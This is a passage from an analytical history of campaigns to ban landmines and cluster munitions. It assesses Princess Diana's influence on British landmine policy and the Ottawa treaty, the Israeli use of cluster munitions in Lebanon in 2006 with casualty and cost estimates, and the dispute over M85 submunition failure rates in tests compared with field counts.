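Michael Howard, the Conservatives' foreign affairs spokesman in 1998, called the first two policies "virtually indistinguishable". He quoted an article by two defence analysts, Paul Bowers and Tom Dodd, who argued that both amounted to an export ban and use only in exceptional circumstances. He had a point about use, but Labour also gave up the self-destructing mines. The Independent's *Britain quits a grisly trade* called this a major victory for campaigners. Labour also joined the Ottawa Process in earnest, whereas Davis had said only, in February, that Britain would support it if it produced more progress with the main exporters.

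Diana's visit is a poor explanation for the May decision. Labour was carrying out a manifesto commitment, and while she was still in Angola, Smithers and Bowcott had described the party's policy as a total ban on trade and manufacture. One speaker in the 1998 debate remembered Peter Truscott, a member of the European Parliament, holding up a mine at a Labour conference four years earlier and urging the party to adopt a ban. The Liberal Democrats had voted for a ban in December 1995.

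The Conservatives did not substantially change their policy when the publicity was at its height, and the substantial changes came when a different party took office. They praised Diana and distanced themselves from the insult, but in February Davis was still defending the policy of April 1996. Days after her visit, the government supported an American initiative for a worldwide ban, and The Independent's *Britain backs US plan for global ban on landmines* suggested that ministers may have sensed public support for her. But the government had already been in favour of a worldwide ban for nine months.

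She may still have made mines more urgent for Labour, since ministers chose to keep this promise, one of many in the manifesto, within three weeks. MAG quotes Lou McGrath, who founded the group with his brother Rae, as saying that Britain declared its moratorium when Diana "decided to come on board". The moratorium did follow her visit, but the election came between the two. A Cabinet paper that mentioned her as a reason for acting quickly would be much better evidence.

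The case for her influence is much stronger in 1998, after her death. Britain had signed the treaty in December 1997 but needed a law before it could ratify. According to Howard, ministers did not send drafting instructions for the bill until 9 June. Tony Blair announced it on 1 July, which would have been Diana's 37th birthday, and it passed all its Commons stages on 10 July. Robin Cook, the foreign secretary, told MPs they would know from their postbags how much she had done to bring the issue home to their constituents. A Guardian article reproduced in Counter-IED Report's *Landmine ban has 'loophole'* (2015) says the government gave in to "intense public pressure" and rushed the law through before the first anniversary of her death.

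Ministers had a second deadline, because the treaty would enter into force after forty ratifications and Cook wanted Britain to be among the first forty. Even so, the dates, the letters and the minister's own words all support the view that Diana's death hurried the Act along. The Irish Times' *Total landmine ban comes into force as Diana tribute* also presents the end of the exception for British forces as a tribute to her. In each case the government had already decided on the direction, and she probably changed only how quickly it acted and the last details.

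MPs also relied on casualty evidence in that debate. The Liberal Democrat spokesman, Menzies Campbell, repeated the Red Cross calculation of what a lifetime of artificial legs costs. Clwyd read from *The Coward's War*, and another Labour MP told colleagues to read an ICRC report on mine injuries. Most of them praised Diana in the same speeches, so it is hard to tell whether she or the evidence did more to persuade Parliament, though few MPs still needed persuading by then.

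The Act left one dispute open. Clause 5 protected British troops from prosecution for taking part in operations in which allies outside the treaty, chiefly the Americans, used mines. Howard argued that this contradicted the treaty's ban on assisting anyone who uses mines. Cook replied that a sergeant who built a bridge should not risk 14 years in prison because an American truck carrying mines had driven over it.

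### The claim that she caused the treaty

McGrath makes the boldest claim for Diana's influence, saying that the treaty was the fastest of its kind ever signed "and it was down to her". MAG also reports that he believes she was largely responsible for influencing the launch of the Ottawa Process. That can hardly be right, because Axworthy launched the process in October 1996, when Austria already had a draft, and Hart described Angola as Diana's first overseas trip since agreeing to support a ban. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Nobel Peace Prize 1997* correctly places Axworthy's challenge before Diana's support, which it says "helped immeasurably".

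Diana may have helped recruit more governments. The number in favour of a binding treaty grew from about fifty in late 1996 to over one hundred, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention. Her visit fell within that period, but so did a series of regional meetings and three Austrian drafts of the treaty. Crediting her with any of the new supporters would require evidence that a government was undecided in January and gave her as a reason for joining. The tributes in Oslo do not show this, because a delegation could admire her without having changed its policy.

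People who led the campaign tend to explain its success in other ways. Jody Williams coordinated the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with it. At a press conference that October, summarised in United Nations (1997), she credited the states that had acted first, the failure of the CCW review, and public pressure, which had led some governments to compete for leadership. In a speech published by Human Rights Watch (2011), a campaigner who had been in Oslo later emphasised governments' willingness to take risks and a coalition that worked in many countries at once. Campaigners and the charities that worked with Diana each have an interest in their own version of events, but Williams's mention of public pressure is compatible with both.

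The negotiations are a better test of Diana's influence, because her death was on delegates' minds when they began. Velin (1997) reports in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* that the rules required a two-thirds majority and that African states made up about a third of the participants. Together they could block any concession to the United States, and they insisted on a ban without exceptions. Several of them, including Angola and Mozambique, were among the most heavily mined countries in the world and already knew the harm mines caused without Diana's publicity.

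The countries whose publics had reacted most strongly did not become noticeably more flexible. The United States had announced on 18 August, before the crash, that it would take part. It praised Diana afterwards but kept asking for exceptions, which The Christian Science Monitor criticized in *US Lauds, but Thwarts, Diana's Call for Mine Ban*. The United States eventually withdrew rather than lose a vote. Britain had joined it in opposing preamble language implying that mines were indiscriminate by nature, but both lost.

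The campaigner in the 2011 speech remembered fearing that many small amendments could undo the text. Diana's death may have made it awkward for other delegations to weaken it, but delegations still proposed at least 57 amendments.

### How much attention she attracted

The third claim, that she brought mines to the attention of a much larger public, is the easiest to believe. The photographs were front-page news in many countries. Even Davis, defending the government in February, said he was pleased with the coverage. Time's *Nobel Boost for Land Mine Ban* said she had boosted the campaign, although it gave the main credit to Williams.

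There are few measurements of how the visit affected public opinion. Harry Cohen, a Labour MP, told the Commons in February 1997 that 90% of people in an opinion poll agreed with Diana that there should be a worldwide ban. He did not say who had carried out the poll or how many people had answered. More importantly, there was no figure from before the visit to compare it with. If, for example, 85% had already favoured a ban in December, she changed few minds. A question that mentions a popular princess will also probably get more agreement than one that does not.

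Gallup found after Diana's death that 50% of Britons and 27% of Americans were mourning her as if they had known her personally. That explains why a British government might hurry through a law in her memory, but the poll measured feelings about Diana, not opinions about mines. The letters Cook received are better evidence of those opinions, because people had to care enough to write, but he did not say how many there were.

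A count of newspaper articles about mines in the months before and after January 1997 would settle much of this, as would monthly donations to the clearance charities, but the people who credit Diana offer neither. HALO did keep figures when her son Prince Harry went to Angola in 2019. Its website briefly had 3,500% more visitors than on a normal September day, but that doesn't show whether donations rose. For 1997, McCann can say only that the pictures made HALO so well known that it managed without a communications team for years.

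Government spending is easier to trace. By early 1997 Britain had spent £22 million on mine clearance over about five years, an average of £4.4 million a year. By July 1998, according to Campbell, it was spending about £10 million a year and planned to double that. Diana had asked for such an increase in her June speech. But Davis had told the Commons in February 1997 that funding was already rising fast, so some of the increase would probably have happened without her.

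The ICRC's advertisements and several years of lobbying by campaigners had also brought the campaign public attention before Diana joined it. Helen Durham, an ICRC lawyer, gives what seems the fairest summary, that Diana added "another layer to the voices of lawyers, humanitarian workers and medical staff". She brought media coverage to the evidence and arguments they already had.

### Why the visit is a poor example of a focusing event

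The visit meets only two of Birkland's five conditions for a focusing event: it was rare, and Angola is a definable place. It was not sudden, because the Red Cross had planned it and chosen the country, and HALO had cleared the lane. Nobody was hurt. British ministers had been making policy on mines for years, so the public was learning about something officials already knew.

Because the visit was planned, the organisers knew beforehand what they wanted the public to conclude and could present the problem and the remedy together, in the arrival speech and the pictures. People rarely have that advantage after a disaster. The Red Cross had been calling for a total ban since 1994, so a proposal was ready when the visit drew attention. But the planning also makes the visit's effect harder to judge, because the organisers went to Angola when governments were already moving towards a ban.

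Diana's death fits the definition of a focusing event better than her visit does. It was sudden and shocking, and ministers heard about it at much the same time as everyone else, though the car crash that killed her had nothing to do with mines. Heslop, in The National's *Princess Diana is still the Halo Trust's inspiration for clearing mine fields* (2022), recalls broadcasters playing the minefield footage around the clock just as negotiators were finishing the treaty. He thinks Blair "would have been a very brave man" not to ratify it after that. He has often wondered whether the treaty gained more from her death than it would have from another twenty years of her campaigning, but says "we'll never know."

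## Cluster submunitions in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war

The 2006 war in Lebanon drew attention to cluster munitions unintentionally, unlike Diana's visit, which the Red Cross had planned to draw attention to mines. The war began on 12 July, when fighters from Hezbollah, a Lebanese political party with its own armed force, ambushed an Israeli border patrol, killed three soldiers and captured two. Israel responded with air strikes, a naval blockade and ground attacks, and the fighting lasted 34 days.

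Both sides used cluster munitions. Hezbollah fired 3,970 rockets at Israel, an unknown number of which were Chinese-made and carried 35 submunitions each. Israel used far more cluster munitions, and most of the evidence concerns its attacks. John Borrie's history for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, follows the UN mine clearance staff who stayed in the area. Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon* (2008) draws on visits to more than 40 towns and villages and interviews with Israeli soldiers.

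### What Israel fired, and when

Israel had used cluster munitions in Lebanon in 1978 and 1982. After the 1982 campaign, the United States stopped supplying them to Israel for six years because of the civilian casualties. In 2006 Israel fired cluster munitions in American rockets and in American and Israeli artillery shells, and dropped American cluster bombs, some with casings stamped 1973 and a one-year warranty. The first cluster attack that Human Rights Watch confirmed in that war hit the village of Blida on 19 July, killing a 60-year-old woman and wounding at least 12 people, seven of them children.

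Israel did not say how many submunitions it had used, so the UN's mine action centre in southern Lebanon estimated the total:

1. A press report said that Israel had fired 160,000 artillery shells. The centre assumed that 10% to 20% of them were cluster shells with 88 submunitions each, which gives 1.4 to 2.8 million.
2. Israeli soldiers told the newspaper Ha'aretz that they had fired 1,800 cluster rockets. At 644 submunitions each, that is another 1.16 million.
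3. The total is therefore between 2.6 and 4 million, not counting the aircraft bombs.

Soldiers told Human Rights Watch that a second battalion had fired another 1,000 rockets, which would raise the estimate to between 3.2 and 4.6 million submunitions. Both ranges depend on a guess about what share of the shells were cluster shells. The figure of 88 submunitions per shell is right for only one type of American shell. The Israeli shells held 49 or 63, so the estimate is too high if Israel fired many of them.

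The number of duds is even less certain because it also depends on the failure rate. Chris Clark, the head of the UN centre, put the average at 25%, while an Israeli army lawyer said it was below 10%.

| Failure rate | Duds from 2.6 million submunitions | Duds from 4 million submunitions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 260,000 | 400,000 |
| 25% | 650,000 | 1,000,000 |

The UN spoke of hundreds of thousands of duds, possibly a million. The higher figure looks doubtful. Clearance teams had destroyed about 140,000 by January 2008, and that October UN staff guessed that 50,000 remained in the areas that most needed clearing. Hezbollah and villagers removed many more without keeping records, but they would have had to remove several hundred thousand for the total to approach a million. Even so, Israel's own failure rate implies a very large number of duds.

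The UN also reported that 90% of the strikes came in the last 72 hours of fighting. Clark based this figure largely on what he had seen and heard during the war, and his staff also asked residents when the attacks had happened. The Security Council called for an end to the fighting on 11 August, Lebanon accepted the next day and Israel the day after, and the ceasefire began at 8 a.m. on 14 August. One Israeli soldier said his unit fired "all the munitions we had" in the last three days. UN observers recorded about 6,000 fire missions a day at the end, up from an average of 2,000, though these included every kind of shell and bomb.

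Other soldiers remembered the timing differently. A launcher commander in a reserve rocket unit said that the unit fired most heavily in early August and then ran short of ammunition, and according to a footnote in the Human Rights Watch report, most of the rocket attacks came before the last three days. If more than half of the 1,800 rockets were fired before then, at most about 85% of all the submunitions can have fallen in the last three days. The UN's figure may still be right, because it is for strikes rather than submunitions. Some Israeli officials told UN investigators that use had risen gradually over the last ten days. The safest conclusion is that Israel fired most of its cluster munitions late in the war, and a great many of them after the Security Council had voted.

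### Israel's legal position

Israel argued that international law did not prohibit cluster munitions and that it had used them lawfully. In a document sent to Human Rights Watch in May 2007, the foreign ministry said that the army had aimed all of them at military targets, mostly in open country. It said the army had fired near built-up areas only at places from which Hezbollah was launching rockets, after warning civilians to leave. According to the ministry, the army had considered other weapons and found that they covered the launching areas less well.

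Cluster munitions, which cover a wide area, had an obvious use against Hezbollah's rocket crews, who fired from groves and fields and tried to escape at once. Israeli rocket units usually shot back within a minute and a half of learning where a launch had taken place.

It is harder to judge whether there were such targets everywhere. Human Rights Watch found clear evidence of Hezbollah forces in only one of the towns and villages it visited, but its researchers worked mostly after the ceasefire, and the few residents who had stayed had mostly been sheltering indoors. Of the 38.7 square kilometres that deminers had confirmed as contaminated by January 2008, about 4.3 (11%) were urban, which fits Israel's statement that it fired mostly at open areas. However, an Israeli rocket commander told Ha'aretz that "we covered entire towns in cluster bombs". The ministry had referred to "a safe distance",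 but in an analysis of UN maps that Human Rights Watch cites, 60% of the strikes were centred within 500 metres of a built-up area.

An attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage expected, and the central legal question was how to assess the two. Israel considered the advantage of the whole operation, while Human Rights Watch assessed each attack separately and counted the people whom duds would injure later. Israel could hardly call this later harm unforeseeable, since army rules, according to a reserve officer, forbade firing cluster munitions into areas that Israeli troops were about to enter.

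The Israeli army held two inquiries. The first found that units had not always followed the chief of staff's orders on cluster munitions. The second, announced in December 2007, accepted that some units had fired into built-up areas against orders but found no breach of international law. The army published neither the full reports nor the evidence, so outsiders could not check the findings. The US State Department concluded in January 2007 that Israel "may have" broken its agreements on the use of American cluster munitions.

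### The UN centre in Tyre

Many mine victims in Cambodia and Angola died far from anyone who kept records. In southern Lebanon, however, the UN had opened a Mine Action Coordination Centre in 2002 because of mines left from earlier wars. The centre was in Tyre, less than 20 kilometres from the border. Clark, a former British soldier, and his deputy, Tekimiti Gilbert, a former New Zealand army engineer, stayed there throughout the war with a few local staff. They expected to find many unexploded bombs and shells afterwards but had no idea how many submunitions there would be.

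Many civilians began driving south on the day of the ceasefire, although the Israeli army warned them not to return yet. It was nearly harvest time in a region where an estimated 70% of household income came from farming. Most of the returning families did not recognize the small cylinders with white ribbons as submunitions. In Habboush, the Hattab family reached home at 9:30 that morning and began clearing up. Musa Hattab picked up a submunition that exploded, killing him and his 13-year-old nephew and injuring four other relatives.

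Clark and Gilbert spent that day looking for passable roads for a food convoy and could not easily see submunitions from a moving car. On 15 August someone called Clark about several casualties in Tibnin, a hill town. He told Borrie that submunitions lay "like a carpet across the centre of the town". People were trying to bring an injured civilian into the hospital, but submunitions covered the road, so Clark and those with him cleared the entrance. Gilbert thought there were at least 150 to 200 in the streets and gardens nearby. These were Israeli M85s, whose self-destruct mechanism should have left very few duds.

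Human Rights Watch reconstructed the attack from interviews with hospital staff. It began at about 5 p.m. on 13 August, 15 hours before the ceasefire, when about 375 people were in the building. The submunitions injured none of them, though one person died of a heart attack that the shelling may have caused. The others could not leave until a bulldozer opened a path the next day. According to Clark, the entrance was still blocked on 15 August, so either the path was very narrow or someone misremembered the date. The researchers found no sign that Hezbollah had used the hospital, but its fighters may have been using a nearby main road.

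The centre then sent out its staff in small teams with GPS devices to record every submunition they saw. A night shift under Rana Elias, who ran the database, entered the results. The UN had identified 10 strike sites within two days of the ceasefire, 170 by 22 August and 962 by January 2008. Better maps from Israel could have saved the teams much of this work. The centre called the maps Israel gave the UN soon after the ceasefire "absolutely useless" because they showed only rough circles where there might be unexploded weapons of any kind. Israel did not hand over technical data and better maps until May 2009.

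On 30 August 2006, 16 days after the ceasefire, Clark presented his findings to CCW delegates in Geneva. By comparison, nearly four years passed between Coupland and Korver's study of mine injuries and the opening of the CCW's review of its mines protocol. Clark's staff could show governments where the submunitions were and whom they had injured that week, so he did not have to wait for a journal to publish his evidence or for anyone to estimate a national total.

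A weakness of this arrangement was that the same small office supplied the main figures for submunitions fired, duds, strike sites and casualties. UNIDIR and Human Rights Watch both relied on it, so when they agree on a number, they are often just using the same database.

### Counting the casualties

The centre counted civilians whom submunitions killed or injured after the ceasefire. It left out people hit during the attacks, and nobody knows how many there were, because hospital staff were too busy to ask which weapon had caused each wound. Most civilians had fled or taken shelter before the heaviest strikes, so the number may have been fairly small.

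| Civilian casualties from 14 August 2006 | Killed | Injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month, UN centre | not given | not given | 57 |
| To 2 January 2008, Landmines Resource Center, Beirut | 19 | 220 | 239 |
| To 15 January 2008, UN centre | 20 | 172 | 192 |
| To 30 September 2008, UN centre | 20 | 195 | 215 |

The 192 casualties in the Human Rights Watch report and the 215 in Borrie's history are consistent. Both counts come from the UN centre, and the second adds 23 injuries and no deaths over the next eight and a half months. Borrie also gives a total of 261 civilian casualties by September 2008, which covers all unexploded weapons, not just submunitions.

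The Beirut count is harder to reconcile. The Landmines Resource Center recorded 47 more casualties than the UN centre by almost the same date, but one fewer death. It may have heard about more minor injuries, or accepted cases that the UN centre attributed to other weapons. If the Beirut figure is right, the UN centre missed about a fifth of the casualties.

Casualties peaked in the first week. Clark told Human Rights Watch that there were 45 civilian casualties that week, which leaves 12 for the next three weeks. That later rate is close to the high teens per month that the centre recorded from October to the end of the year. By 2008 the rate was below three a month. Warnings and clearance must have helped, but the early peak also reflects the many people who returned at once to houses and gardens full of submunitions.

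Later casualties were more often people at work in the fields. Shadi Aoun, a 26-year-old farmer in Tair Debbe, found more than a thousand submunitions in his orange orchard and could not afford to wait for the army to clear them. He and others had blown up over 800 by setting fires beside them. On 13 September he lifted a box holding another 80, the bottom gave way, and the explosion broke both his legs. Some children touched submunitions because they mistook them for toys or a perfume bottle. As of January 2008, 61 of the 192 casualties on the UN list were under 18.

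The UN centre listed clearance workers separately, and by the end of September 2008 it had recorded 14 killed and 41 injured in accidents. A few of these accidents may have involved mines, but submunitions caused the great majority. Earlier figures are inconsistent. Human Rights Watch, citing the same UN list, gives 29 casualties among deminers in one place and 42, including 17 deaths, in another. A death toll cannot fall from 17 to 14, so the lists must have defined clearance workers differently. Clearance workers accounted for 14 of the 34 deaths in the September figures, or about 40%, although there were far fewer of them than civilians.

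About 9% of the civilian casualties died, compared with a third of the mine victims in the household surveys of the 1990s. Distances in southern Lebanon are short and several towns had working hospitals, which probably saved lives.

These numbers are small compared with those for mines. In 1997 alone, Cambodia recorded over six times as many new casualties as the UN centre counted in southern Lebanon in two years. The toll in Lebanon was unusual in that it came from one identifiable set of attacks and began on a known morning, with people already there to record it.

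### The economic cost

*Counting the cost* (2008), by the British campaigning charity Landmine Action with support from the UN Development Programme, put the cost of the contamination at between $153.8 million and $233.2 million. The total consists of lost farm production, internationally funded clearance and warning programmes, and the economic cost of deaths and injuries. According to Borrie's *Capturing the cost of cluster munitions* (2008), the charity compared satellite images of land use with records from the mine action database.

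Donors had spent about $120 million on clearance and warnings by May 2008. This is more than half of even the higher total, so most of the estimate is foreign spending rather than Lebanese farmers' lost income. The farmers' losses were still severe. Landmine Action calculated that 3,105 landowners lost an average of about $8,000 each in production, roughly $25 million altogether, when Lebanon's annual output per person was $5,300.

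The losses are difficult to measure exactly because some farmers worked contaminated land anyway. Human Rights Watch saw villagers picking olives with several dozen duds around the trees and ladders. These families kept some of their income by accepting a risk that is reflected only in the casualty figures, if at all. The estimate also leaves out what the Lebanese government paid for its army's clearance work, so the full cost was higher. Landmine Action published the estimate in May 2008, the month governments finished negotiating the treaty, so it came too late to influence the decision to start negotiations.

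### The response from August to November 2006

On 22 August the Cluster Munition Coalition (2006), an alliance of groups seeking restrictions on the weapon, used the casualties in Lebanon to press CCW members to open negotiations that November. It had wanted such talks before the war and pointed out that Belgium and Norway had already acted. The New York Times published an article headed "No Place for Cluster Bombs" on 26 August. Four days later Jan Egeland, the UN's emergency relief coordinator, called Israel's use of the weapon "completely immoral". Borrie describes the media attention as massive and the public concern as great but fleeting.

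The aftermath of the war fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event much better than Diana's visit does. It was sudden and harmful, it affected a definable place, and most governments and newspaper readers learned how bad it was at about the same time. It was also rare in scale, because nobody had used so many cluster munitions since the 1991 Gulf War.

Egeland went further on 7 November, when the CCW's review conference opened in Geneva, and asked all states to stop using cluster munitions immediately. JURIST's *UN humanitarian chief calls for immediate freeze on cluster munitions use* (2006) quotes him as saying that the freeze should last until governments had put "effective legal instruments" in place. Borrie calls it unprecedented for the relief coordinator to use his position in this way. Ross Mountain, an official from the same UN relief office, had already asked CCW members for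 a freeze on behalf of the main humanitarian agencies in the Inter-Agency Standing Committee's *A Call for a Freeze on the Use of Cluster Munitions* (2003). The war gave Egeland a much larger audience for the same demand.

UN officials did not all call for the same restrictions. According to UN News' *Annan calls for immediate action to curb use of cluster bombs*, Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked the same conference only for a freeze on using cluster munitions against military targets in or near populated areas. He also wanted states to stop transferring inaccurate and unreliable types and to dispose of them. These measures would have allowed armies to keep newer models and fire them in open country.

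The ICRC's *The need for urgent international action on cluster munitions* (2006), issued the day before, presents Lebanon as the latest case of a problem nearly 40 years old and common to almost every conflict in which armies had used cluster munitions.

Two UN investigations also condemned Israel's attacks. Four independent experts reported in October 2006 that Israel had failed to distinguish between civilians and military targets and had caused disproportionate harm. In November, a UN Human Rights Council commission of inquiry went further, finding that, given the foreseeable number of duds, the attacks amounted to "a de facto scattering of anti-personnel mines", and that Israel had deliberately made farmland unusable. Human Rights Watch, which was also very critical of Israel, said the commission did not explicitly cite the evidence for deliberate intent.

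Borrie objects to comparing unexploded submunitions with mines because the submunitions are less predictable. In October 2008 he saw an armed one in a wheat field that, he was told, the farmer had ploughed a dozen times or more since the war. A mine would probably have exploded the first time. But either would have posed much the same problem for the farmer. The comparison was also useful to campaigners, who could link cluster munitions with mines as they had once linked mines with poison gas.

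Both investigations urged governments to add cluster munitions to the list of banned weapons. The commission's report is dated 23 November, six days after Norway announced a negotiation outside the CCW, so it cannot have influenced that decision.

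## Test results against field evidence: the dispute over failure rates

The M85 submunitions that Chris Clark found around the hospital in Tibnin were of a type that several governments planned to keep. Britain, Norway and others accepted that older cluster munitions left too many duds, but considered a modern submunition acceptable if it had a self-destruct mechanism and a failure rate below 1%. If they were right, a treaty needed to ban only the older types. The first good evidence of how such a submunition performed in a war came from southern Lebanon, where it failed far more often than in tests.

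### Where the 1% limit came from

In July 2004 Norway told CCW members that it would accept no more than 1% duds from any submunition, whatever the weather or terrain. According to Borrie's history for UNIDIR, the government was confident that its own artillery shells already met this limit. British officials made a similar claim for the M85 in March 2005.

Campaigners also used the 1% figure. Human Rights Watch's *Time to Take Stock* urged the United States to stop using submunitions with a higher dud rate, which would have ruled out most of the American stock. Human Rights Watch reported that only 30,990 of 728 million American submunitions had self-destruct devices, and that most types had failure rates of 2% to 6% in official tests.

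Nobody seems to have derived the 1% limit from the harm that duds do. In 2006 Richard Moyes of Landmine Action suggested that people ask the Norwegian government, "Why 1% not 2%?" He guessed that producers and armies had chosen the lowest rate they thought they could reach in tests. A government that relied on the limit had to explain why that many duds would be tolerable.

### How the M85 works

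Israel Military Industries developed the M85 submunition because American ones failed so often. Britain fired it from the L20A1 shell. Norway had it in a German shell, under its German name, DM1385. The Norwegian armed forces called their shells "cargo ammunition" and maintained that they were not cluster munitions. In early 2006 Tormod Strand, a journalist at the broadcaster NRK, and Grethe Østern of Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance charity that wanted a ban, established that they were. Norway had 53,000 such shells of two types, about 40% of its artillery ammunition.

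The M85 weighs 292 grams and works in four steps:

1. At a height of 400 to 600 metres, a charge pushes 49 submunitions out of the spinning shell.
2. The ribbon trailing behind each one unscrews the firing pin, which frees a small slide in the fuze.
3. The spin throws the slide outwards, which brings the detonator under the firing pin. The submunition is now armed, and the same movement lights a 15-second delay.
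4. On impact the pin should strike the detonator. If that fails, the delay should set the detonator off five to seven seconds later.

The self-destruct mechanism therefore works only if the submunition has armed, and it depends on the same detonator as the main fuze. A torn ribbon, a jammed slide or a bad detonator disables both fuzes. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) counted at least 20 possible causes of failure before either fuze is ready to work. Colin King was a former British bomb-disposal officer, Ove Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and the Norwegian foreign ministry paid for their study.

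### The tests at Hjerkinn

The British Army tested its M85 shells in late 2005 at Hjerkinn, a mountain firing range in Norway, and recorded a failure rate of 2.3%. Landmine Action obtained the figure through a freedom of information request. The Ministry of Defence preferred to combine it with a rate of 0.74% from acceptance tests, which gave 1.9%. For that average to be right, about three-quarters of the submunitions must have come from the 2005 trial. Norway's own test that year gave 2.04%, but the defence minister did not know about it and kept defending the 1% figure in the media.

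In June 2006 the minister suspended use of the shells until the army had carried out a larger trial. That September, gunners fired 192 M85 shells from 17 and 21 kilometres away onto a flat field of sand and gravel, where sensors recorded the time and place of every explosion. The shells held 9,408 submunitions and left 104 duds:

104 / 9,408 = 1.11%

This was just over the limit, but the trial was too small to distinguish 1.11% from 1%. If each submunition fails independently of the others, the standard error is

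√(0.0111 × 0.9889 / 9,408) ≈ 0.0011

or 0.11 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about twice that distance on either side, from 0.9% to 1.3%. If the true rate had been exactly 1%, a trial of this size would still have left 104 or more duds about one time in six.

Norway could not have claimed to meet the standard either. King and colleagues calculate that a test of 10,000 submunitions can support a claim of a failure rate below 1%, with 95% confidence, only if it leaves at most 83 duds. The real uncertainty was probably greater than in this calculation, because submunitions from the same shell may not fail independently. They share the same spin, and one that explodes in the air can damage others.

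The average also hides a difference between the two propellant charges the gunners used.

| Charge | Submunitions | Duds | Failure rate | 95% interval (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92% | 0.69–1.16% |
| Higher | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47% | 1.05–1.89% |
| Both | 9,408 | 104 | 1.11% | 0.89–1.32% |

At the higher charge, the interval starts just above 1%. A government that applied the limit to each charge separately would have had some reason to fail the weapon, while one that applied it to the average could not have decided either way. A treaty with a 1% limit would have had to specify whether the limit applied to each charge or to the average.

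The trial hardly tested the self-destruct mechanism, because hard gravel sets off the main fuze very reliably. Only 26 submunitions destroyed themselves, and another nine armed but did not explode, so the mechanism worked in 74% of the 35 cases where it had a chance to. Without it there would have been 130 duds, a failure rate of 1.38%. The low failure rate was therefore due mostly to the main fuze and the hard ground, rather than to the self-destruct mechanism that governments gave as their reason for keeping the weapon.

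### Counting duds in the olive groves

Dullum's establishment had conducted the trial, and he could not reconcile its result with the reports from Lebanon. In late October 2006, before the result was public, he accepted an invitation from Norwegian People's Aid to visit Lebanon. On the first day he argued with Clark, insisting that thorough tests had found a failure rate of just 1%. He told Borrie that after they visited the strike sites, "I had to admit that Chris was right."

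Dullum estimated that 5% to 10% of the M85s had failed. His estimate was an impression from a short visit, but it deserves some weight because he had trusted the tests before he arrived.

An earlier warning had come from Iraq, where British forces fired 2,098 M85 shells in 2003, assuming that 0.74% of the submunitions would fail. Knut Furunes, a bomb-disposal expert who worked there with Norwegian engineers, usually found two or three duds per shell and sometimes four, a failure rate of 4% to 8%, though nobody had kept systematic records.

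King and colleagues set out to replace such impressions with counts. The UN centre and the clearance organisations had listed 107 places with either M85s or a nearly identical Israeli submunition without a self-destruct mechanism. The researchers confirmed M85s at 19 of them and studied six in detail. At four of the six, a trained clearance team searched the surface and then used detectors to search to a depth of 20 centimetres.

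Without Israel's firing data, the researchers had to work out how many shells had opened over each site. They looked for empty casings, the craters the casings had made, and the heavy base parts that fall off when a shell opens. At three sites they found enough evidence to calculate a failure rate.

| Site | Shells that opened normally | Submunitions | Duds | Published failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
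| CBU 804, near Aytarun | 4 at most | 196 | 19 | at least 9.6% |
| CBU 805, near Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha, Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Together these sites had 42 duds from 392 submunitions, or 10.7%. At a fourth site the researchers could not count the shells, but a film showed about 20 duds in an area 50 metres square. To leave that many duds at a 1% failure rate, about 40 shells would have had to hit the same spot, and there was no sign of that.

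The researchers left out shells that had opened too low or not at all, because these reveal little about the submunition itself. Three such shells at Bafliyah left another 43 duds, which also endangered the farmer who owned the land. Including these shells would raise the failure rate there to 25%.

### How reliable is the 10% figure?

Eight shells is a small sample compared with the 192 at Hjerkinn, and one of the three rates comes from a single shell. The 95% interval for the combined rate is roughly 8% to 14% if submunitions fail independently, but it should be wider because failure rates differ between shells. Even so, a failure rate of 1% would have left about four duds at these sites, and the teams found 42.

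The choice of sites is a more serious problem. Clearance teams reported places where they had found duds, so a shell that left none would never have entered the sample. The size of this bias can be estimated. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance that all 49 submunitions in a shell explode would be

0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 61%

The other 39% of shells would leave an average of 1.26 duds each, an apparent failure rate of 2.6%. Selection could therefore more than double a rate of 1%, but it could hardly raise it to 10% unless a few shells were much worse than the rest.

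The number of shells could also be wrong, but 17 duds at CBU 805 would require about 35 shells if the failure rate were 1%. The researchers found evidence of three, plus one that had not opened. The best evidence for a lower failure rate is from Kfar Seer, where the Mines Advisory Group estimated 1.5% to 3% after a quick clearance. The group recommended a full search, expecting to find more duds.

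King and colleagues' evidence shows that the M85 often failed far more than 1% of the time. They do not claim to know its average failure rate across all of southern Lebanon, and their evidence is too limited to establish whether that average was 6% or 12%.

### Why the M85 did worse in war

Spin is one likely cause. The fuze of each M85 sits inside the base of the next, and if they separate roughly as they leave the shell, the edge of one can crush the other's fuze and jam the slide. A larger propellant charge makes the shell spin faster, which makes this damage more likely. The fastest shells at Hjerkinn left the gun at 791 metres per second, while Israel had longer guns that could fire shells at 930 metres per second. The researchers did not know which charges Israel had used.

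Spin cannot be the whole explanation, because a jammed slide leaves a submunition unarmed, and about half the duds in Lebanon were fully armed. Only nine of the 104 duds at Hjerkinn were. If the failure rate in Lebanon was about 10%, unarmed duds were roughly five times as common there as in the trial, and armed duds about fifty times as common. To leave so many armed duds, either the self-destruct mechanism worked less often than in Norway, or it still worked three times in four and the main fuze failed in about one submunition in five.

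Age could have contributed to both kinds of failure. The M85s in Lebanon dated from 1990, so they were about 16 years old, while those at Hjerkinn were eight or nine. King and colleagues doubt that this mattered much in well-kept ammunition. But they also note that the burning delay in a self-destruct mechanism ages faster than other parts. The large increase in armed duds is a reason to take age more seriously than they do. Furunes's estimate from Iraq suggests that age mattered less, because the British shells there were newer and still seem to have left 4% to 8% duds.

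King and colleagues argue that conditions in southern Lebanon were favourable, with mostly hard ground, good weather and professional crews under little fire. Their argument is only partly convincing, because they also report that many submunitions caught in olive trees and that the site at Bafliyah was in a steep valley. A defender of the 1% limit could therefore still call Lebanon an unusually hard test. Norway tried to test the effect of vegetation in 1999 by planting spruce trees on the range. No submunition caught in them, and the testers concluded that vegetation made no difference. Even if Lebanon was unusually hard, armies do fight among olive trees and on slopes, and a limit that holds only on gravel is of little use to the people who live there.

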